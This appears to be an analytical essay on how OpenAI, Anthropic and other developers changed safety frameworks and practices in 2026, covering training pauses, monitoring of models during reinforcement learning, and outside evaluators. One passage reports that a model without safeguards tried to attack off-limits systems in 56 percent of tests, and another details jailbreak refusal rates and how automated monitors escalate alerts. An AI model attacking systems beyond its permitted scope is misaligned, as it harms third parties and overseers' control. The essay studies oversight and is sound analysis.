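OpenAI may have halted training a second time in September. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on October 23, eight weeks after the large run restarted, ends with a section on resuming frontier training. That could mean OpenAI had stopped training again, or that it was only then clearing the remaining runs. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) says OpenAI's autumn delay lasted around six weeks, but gives no source. If that is right, the delay probably cost OpenAI more than the two-week pause in the summer.

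### What the restraint cost OpenAI

OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it runs reinforcement learning or tool-using tests on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it had rated High in cybersecurity. Automated detectors check the model's activity continuously and pass suspicious cases to slower, more expensive automated reviewers. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

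OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the compute used for the inference it covers. (Inference means running a model, as opposed to updating its weights.) If the company monitored half of its inference, the overhead would be about 10 percent of all inference compute and a smaller share of its total computing. OpenAI says it will not bill customers for the monitoring (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

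The effect of the delays is harder to measure. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and on August 18 a significant number of research projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems. A two-week stop in training for models close to launch is a real loss when competitors are months apart at most, even though a company has an obvious interest in describing its caution as expensive.

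OpenAI also restricted the product. When it designated Astra Critical on September 1, it planned to offer the most advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers, and later through Daybreak Blue, a program for defensive security work. The safeguards would also affect ordinary users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that false alarms could interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, and that tasks run through the API would stop. These restrictions probably cost OpenAI some revenue, but it stayed in the market and on November 5 announced GPT-6 Cyber, a product for cybersecurity work.

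### Whether the framework required it

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) was broadly right that the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown, but version 2 required more. OpenAI had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and version 2 specified none. OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. It can argue that it specified the safeguards on August 7 and only had to stop work that fell short of them. A stricter reader could answer that these safeguards were inadequate because OpenAI was still building some of them.

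The release decision left even more to OpenAI's judgment. Twenty-five days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It published some evidence. In a set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack off-limits systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to in 56 percent of these tests, and Astra in none.

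These are large improvements, but version 2 contains no number that a Critical model has to reach. Under the 2023 beta, Astra would have needed a rating of Medium or below with its safeguards on. It might not have got one if testers had applied the beta's "worst known case" strictly, because about one in twelve jailbreak requests still got past the model's own refusals, though other safeguards might have stopped those. So the April 2025 rewrite may have made this release easier. But the rewrite came almost seventeen months before the release, so the old ceiling would not count as binding even under the twelve-month window.

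Even with that caveat, August 2026 is a clear counterexample to the claim that developers loosen commitments that bind. The halt commitment was binding because it required OpenAI to stop at least some of its work on Astra, and OpenAI kept it. The company did not loosen the rule beforehand, publicly acknowledged that the threshold might apply, and then designated the model Critical when it could have kept calling the evidence preliminary.

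This case is a weaker counterexample than compliance with a fixed rule would have been. OpenAI could set the safeguards, judge whether they were sufficient, and resume when satisfied, so it had less reason to change the text than a company facing a hard limit.

### The rewrite that has not appeared

OpenAI had planned to update its framework before any model reached Critical, so the rewrite it announced in August was already late when it designated Astra as Critical. Most of the framework dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

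There is no sign that OpenAI had published a new version by early December. It is therefore impossible to code the rewrite as stricter or looser, and version 2 still governs Critical models. OpenAI has instead described its new practices in a series of posts:

- **September 28:** OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify the practice.
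- **October 23:** The post on the training environment describes offline systems for training and testing. OpenAI used its strongest models to search them for weaknesses.
- **November 18:** OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides safeguards into three stages: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

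By November, OpenAI was monitoring its models in most internal and external uses, and in every internal use that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). This is much stricter than version 2 in one respect, because it covers models well below Critical. But the posts don't replace the missing list of safeguards for Critical models, and OpenAI can change a practice without revising its framework. California's requirement that developers comply with their published frameworks may not cover practices described only in a blog post.

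The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which applies the framework, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the newspaper is right, OpenAI disbanded the group that assessed catastrophic risks shortly before its first Critical model.

### Anthropic's pauses in November

When OpenAI slowed down in August, Anthropic said it saw no need to do the same. On November 30, Dario Amodei announced several measures, and some news coverage confused them. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), for example, applied the six-week figure to the release of a model, but it refers to the training of the next model.

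Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, which pushed back some launches. The pause ends when the classifiers are good enough, but Amodei gave no date or required test score. Anthropic also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls.

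Separately, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. The delay runs from November to January and lasts at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect its model weights better and to improve the model's alignment, and it may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the decision.

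Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out without seeing Anthropic's training schedule. It is also unclear how much Anthropic gave up by pausing releases, because the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was only three weeks old.

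Moving staff was a more visible cost. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. The rise doesn't show that the delay cost Anthropic nothing, since investors may have expected the delay to reduce the risk of an expensive accident or harsher regulation.

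The smallest of the measures concerns the use of AI to build better AI. In what it calls an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving the abilities of future models. That is about a fifth of the wait Amodei proposed for legislation, which was perhaps 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer almost indescribably inadequate. He assumes that dangerous self-improvement might take six more generations of Claude, so the waits would add 84 days in total.

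Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, probably with international coordination. This objection is about the size of the response, while the cost-asymmetry hypothesis is only about its expense to the company. A delay can be expensive for the company that accepts it even if it is far too short to make AI safe.

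### Whether Anthropic's policy required the pauses

Anthropic had declared three weeks earlier that its AI research threshold was met, so its two remaining promises to delay were relevant. But neither promise applies in a close race with a careless competitor. Amodei did not attribute the pauses to either one, and called the company's actions "voluntary and unilateral".

Anthropic's policy also commits it to maintain its ASL-3 protections, including classifiers. That commitment could have justified holding back a model that made the existing protections less effective. But the reason Amodei gave was that more capable models need a higher standard than the current one.

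The duty to pause that Anthropic removed in February might have required a longer delay than the one that began in November, lasting until Anthropic's security could keep states from stealing the weights. The November delay is also partly for better security, but it ends when Anthropic is satisfied, whether or not its security meets that standard.

### Access for outside assessors

Both companies also let outsiders see more of their work. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. CyberScoop reports that the embedded evaluators also include SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

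In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

This access scores 2 for loss of control on the 0 to 3 scale. The assessors can embarrass a company by publishing what they find, but they can't stop a training run or a release. The access may still help expose later loosening, because outsiders who know a company's internal practices are more likely to notice if it weakens them. Anthropic had not written the arrangement into its Responsible Scaling Policy by December 2, and OpenAI had no new framework to put it in.

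### Conduct without a commitment

| Measure | Cost | Did the framework require it? | Rule in the framework by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses Astra work that falls short on security | 3 | Yes, at least in part | The Critical rule in version 2, unchanged |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks | 3 | Not for models below Critical | None |
| OpenAI holds its largest run | 3 | Possibly | None |
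| OpenAI monitors models at Sol level and above | 2 | Not for models below Critical | None |
| OpenAI restricts Astra's strongest cyber abilities | 3 | It required safeguards, but not this one | None |
| Anthropic pauses general releases | 3 | Probably not | None |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | 3 | Probably not | None |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using new models for research | 1 to 2 | No | None |
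| Both companies embed outside assessors | 2 | No | None |

Most of these measures are expensive, but most don't create a lasting rule. Anthropic can start its next pretraining run in January without revising its policy, and it isn't committed to a similar delay for the model after that. The tightening claim is about policy revisions, so none of these voluntary measures counts as a costly tightening.

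If the companies later write these practices into their frameworks, whether the change counts as cheap will depend on the baseline. For example, if OpenAI makes its monitoring mandatory in the new Preparedness Framework, the commitment will cost almost nothing beyond what the company was spending the month before, but it will add a large and lasting expense relative to its practice before July 2026. A coder who always uses the most recent practice as the baseline will therefore record a cheap tightening even when the company took on the cost only a few months before it changed the text. It would be fairer to score the change against both baselines, and report both scores, whenever a developer adopted the practice within the previous year.

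### Framework, incident or pressure

The two-week pause was the measure most directly linked to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but two weeks later it wrote that it had paused training after the incident to harden its infrastructure. The pause also covered models other than Astra, so the Critical rule can't be the only reason for it. The monitoring of less capable models closes the gap that the incident exposed.

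Political pressure was also growing. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed security incidents of their own, and members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. By November, voters had elected a new Democratic House majority after a campaign in which AI was a major issue.

Anthropic also faced pressure directed at it specifically. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with it, and a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that it was not a safe AI lab. On November 19, the day of its stock market debut, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. Nolan also mentions rumors that the company had found ways to defeat encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on December 5 that they had found cryptographic weaknesses, but there is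 no public evidence that these findings caused the delay.

These pressures make it hard to attribute the November pauses to Anthropic's policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own near-term disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by pressures that are not obvious. Amodei's explanation, that the company chose a higher standard without an incident prompting it, is compatible with any mix of conviction and pressure.

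The framework's influence is clearest on August 7, when OpenAI singled out Astra within a day of finding that it could not rule out that Astra had reached a threshold written sixteen months earlier. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident, and no outsider had tested it and publicly raised an alarm.

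## Other explanations for the same pattern

A developer may rewrite a rule just as the rule starts to delay its models because it wants to escape the rule. It could also do so because it learned from the first real case, because a new law specified what it had to write, because its rivals had no such rule, or because it writes its framework mainly for show. Each of these other explanations predicts something that the cost-asymmetry hypothesis does not.

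### Learning from the first real case

Developers wrote most of their early thresholds before any model was close to them. Some flaws only become visible when staff have to apply a rule. For example, a laboratory trial may take longer than the time between two models, or a metric may turn out to measure the wrong thing. Developers will then mostly revise the thresholds that models are near or have reached, even if nobody wants to escape them. Karnofsky's defense of Anthropic's version 3.0 is partly an argument of this kind.

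If developers revise their commitments as they learn from experience, they should also tighten some rules at thresholds their models are reaching, because they will find some rules too weak when they first apply them to a real case. Developers have made a few such changes. Google DeepMind raised its security standard while its models were setting off the cybersecurity alert, and Meta widened its definition of a frontier model when it had a model affected by the change.

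OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident also looks like learning. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that the company asked the state in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. The law's disclosure rules didn't cover the break-in, which OpenAI disclosed voluntarily. A company that only wanted to avoid burdens would be unlikely to ask for a legal duty it can't revise on its own. But OpenAI had already started monitoring its models during training, so the duty would require little extra work from it, while rivals might have to catch up. OpenAI also proposed a narrow definition of the incidents to monitor for, covering only models that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information.

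If a company learns that a number is wrong, we would expect it to sometimes substitute a better one. Zhu observes that companies repeatedly delete the numbers from their thresholds instead. DeepMind dropped its "2x" and Anthropic its fourfold compute trigger without replacing them. xAI did the same with its two limits, which were among the easiest for outsiders to check. There are exceptions, such as the cost limit that Anthropic added to its AI research threshold in version 3.4. A developer that deletes a number may have learned that nobody can set a sensible one yet, or it may have wanted more leeway, and readers can't tell which from the text alone.

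### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers developers a voluntary way to comply. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). If developers are adding commitments because of these laws, the new commitments should match the legal texts and appear around these dates, however much they burden developers.

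Under the Code, a framework must set out risk tiers, the safeguards for each tier, an estimate of when the developer will reach the next tier, and who in the company is responsible. Signatories must also assess certain risks for every covered model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, lists four such risks: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

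OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers the same four. OpenAI uses it both as the framework that California requires and as its public summary under the Code. The document includes manipulation, although OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework thirteen months earlier. Ease of compliance alone can't explain why a category that OpenAI had chosen to remove came back in a document written for regulators. But the new text also requires very little, since OpenAI sets no risk tiers for manipulation, calls its approach "exploratory", and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it.

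Several other additions have a similar match:

| Addition | Likely legal source | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI covers harmful manipulation | The Code's list of risks | 0 to 1 |
| OpenAI counts harm from 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk | 0 to 1 |
| OpenAI describes who is responsible and how it updates the framework | The Code's list of required contents | 0 |
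| Anthropic's compliance framework promises a changelog with reasons within thirty days | SB 53's rule on material changes, and the Code's on changelogs | 0 |
| Microsoft screens every model that frontier AI laws cover | The EU, California and New York laws | 1 to 2 |

Meta provides a small natural experiment. It declined to sign the Code, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, but it has to follow SB 53. That California law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, but not mass manipulation. Version 2 of Meta's framework added loss of control as a risk domain, but not manipulation. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed the Code, and each now covers manipulation in at least one document. The comparison is imperfect because the AI Act applies to Meta even though it didn't sign the Code.

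The dates also fit. Zhu traced six revisions made before January 1, 2026, in which developers added 19 commitments for every 100 in the old texts. In the six made after that date, they added 46 per 100, or 30 excluding Meta. But models were also more capable in 2026, which could have prompted additions without any law.

The legal explanation is therefore a serious alternative to the tightening claim, but it doesn't show that the additions were burdensome. SB 53 is "a very light-touch approach that focuses on transparency", according to an analysis by the California Assembly. A developer that copies such a law into its framework will mostly add undemanding procedures chosen by the legislature. The companies had some influence on that choice. OpenAI opposed SB 53, and the governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before.

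Illinois may offer a cleaner test. Its law requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit takes some control away from the developer, so it is not an easy commitment to make. If developers that have so far avoided firm audit commitments make them as the deadline approaches, the law will be a better explanation than ease.

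The laws explain loosenings less well, since loosenings made up 78 percent of changes to existing commitments in revisions before 2026 and 72 percent in revisions since. But a law can make loosening easier if a company writes a separate document to comply with it. OpenAI designates the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53 and keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. A breach of the Preparedness Framework may therefore not violate SB 53, and OpenAI can weaken that document without changing the one written for regulators.

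### Rivals without the rule

A rule that delays a model costs a developer more when competitors have no such rule, because customers can leave in the meantime. Competition is therefore one reason commitments become expensive, and to that extent it is part of the cost-asymmetry hypothesis. But the two explanations imply different timing. If competition drives revisions, we would expect a developer to loosen its rules when its rivals advance, even if its own models are far from every threshold, and to write exceptions that depend on what its rivals do.

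The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all contain such exceptions. These clauses are good evidence that competition matters, because a company that only wanted to loosen a rule could have deleted it or changed "will" to "may". There is no public record of any of the three companies using its clause to justify a release, so competition may have influenced the wording of the frameworks more than the companies' decisions.

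It is almost impossible to test whether competition explains the timing of revisions, because leading developers are rarely more than a few months apart and nearly every revision comes soon after some rival's advance. A better test would be a developer that had reached one of its safety thresholds and had no close competitor, but no such developer exists. If competition were the cause of loosening, that developer would keep its rule. If developers loosen rules because they bind, it would still be tempted to drop it.

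If competition explains the pattern, companies should also accept rules for everyone that they won't follow alone. For example, Amodei proposed a much longer legally required wait before using new models for AI research than the one Anthropic adopted voluntarily. OpenAI's request to California also fits this explanation. But a company that supports a law gives up nothing until the law passes, which weakens this evidence.

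In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down without waiting for the other to make the same promise. This is the main evidence that competition doesn't explain the whole pattern.

### Frameworks as display

Zhu considers two theories of why organizations describe themselves selectively. In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, then keep those structures separate from their daily work, a practice called decoupling. Nils Brunsson's *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989) describes a similar gap between what organizations say and what they do. If safety frameworks are mainly for display, a developer should publicize its additions and remove commitments quietly, whether or not the commitments are burdensome.

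The other theory comes from Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. In a specialized organization, nobody sees all the small changes together, so whoever writes the changelog leaves out what colleagues changed elsewhere. This would make changelogs incomplete, but it doesn't explain why they would omit more loosenings than tightenings. On Zhu's strict reading, they do omit more loosenings, and Zhu concludes that decoupling fits better. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything, because changelog writers may simply be proud of the new parts.

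Microsoft's 2026 changelog is a good example of the pattern. The company listed both risks it had added but didn't mention that it had loosened two of its schedules.

Other evidence fits the display explanation poorly. On the strict reading, developers' accounts omit 62 percent of additions, compared with 52 percent of tightenings of existing commitments, so developers do not publicize many of their additions. Anthropic also explained the removal of its unilateral pause at length, although under the display explanation a company should say least about its most embarrassing change. And in late 2026 practice was stricter than the text, as OpenAI and Anthropic accepted delays and monitoring that their frameworks did not clearly require.

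If commitments are made for display, that would also complicate the claim that companies loosen the ones that bind, because a company that ignores a rule has no need to rewrite it. OpenAI left its promise of independent audits in the beta framework for sixteen months while, in Stein-Perlman's account, not carrying it out. SB 53 gives companies a reason to remove such promises, because it requires developers to comply with the framework they publish under it. A company may now delete promises it never kept, and a coder who reads only the old text will record the loss of a binding commitment. To tell the difference, the coder has to check whether the company's conduct changed after the revision.

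### Microsoft and Naver as a comparison

There is no public sign that Microsoft or Naver had a model near one of its thresholds when it revised its framework. If developers loosen commitments because their models are near a threshold, these two companies should have loosened relatively few.

Microsoft loosened nine of the 13 commitments it materially changed, and Naver loosened 11 of 15. Their combined rate is 71 percent, close to the 76 percent for the other five developers.

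Microsoft moved its framework review from every six months to every twelve and also relaxed its testing schedule. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) required the company to repeat its detailed capability assessments at least every six months. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) requires a new one only if a deployed model's risk profile changes materially. Microsoft also dropped a sentence about automatically monitoring its models' written reasoning.

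Microsoft attributes the slower review to "regulatory obligations", and twelve months is the longest interval that the Code allows between assessments of a framework. But the Code also allowed Microsoft to keep reviewing every six months, so a legal minimum seems to have replaced a stricter voluntary promise. Microsoft says it changed its capability assessments because of "emerging industry standards". METR's template still includes a full assessment of the most capable model every six months, unless the model hasn't changed.

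The same revision also tightens some commitments. Microsoft used to screen models that it expected to be at the frontier, or that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. It now screens any model that frontier AI laws cover, and the EU presumes that its law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of Microsoft's old figure. Microsoft also added a round of screening after the later stages of training. The two new risk categories, loss of control and harmful manipulation, have no thresholds yet.

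Naver changed its framework because its business had changed. It does not appear to have been escaping a rule that was about to delay a model. In 2024 it named two risks, misuse and the "severe disempowerment of the human species", and aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) concerns services such as a shopping agent, which may combine Naver's own models with those of other companies. It builds on the misuse risks only and has no fixed testing interval. Naver also cites South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026. It promises to assess services before launch, and evaluate them again afterwards, if they fall within the law's high-impact areas and could seriously affect people.

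These two cases weaken one common argument for the claim that developers loosen commitments that bind. Companies far from any threshold loosen a similarly high share of the commitments they change, so a high share isn't evidence that a company was near a threshold. Testing the claim also requires knowing how often companies loosen commitments that don't bind.

Microsoft loosened nine of its 40 old commitments (23 percent), and Naver loosened 11 of 17 (65 percent). Suppose another developer loosens four of its six binding commitments. If Microsoft's rate is normal for idle commitments, chance alone would produce four or more loosenings about 3 percent of the time, so the result would be strong evidence that binding commitments are loosened more often. At Naver's rate, the figure is about 64 percent, and the result would be no evidence at all. At the two companies' combined rate, it is about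 12 percent.

The baseline is also somewhat imperfect, because a company can be far from every threshold and still have binding commitments. Microsoft's old review schedule, for instance, would have required another discussion by about August 2026. That discussion would have taken little effort, but the new text did not require it.

Microsoft's pause pledge is some evidence that developers loosen rules mainly when the rules start to bind. Microsoft kept, word for word, its promise to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had models closer to their thresholds, and the Future of Life Institute found that all four weakened their pause pledges. But Microsoft's pledge is only one case, and the word "sufficiently" is loose enough that keeping the promise may never constrain the company much.

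More cases should become available. Zhu's corpus contains only one version of the frameworks from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA. If these companies' models are still far from any threshold when the companies first revise their frameworks, the comparison group could grow from two companies to seven.
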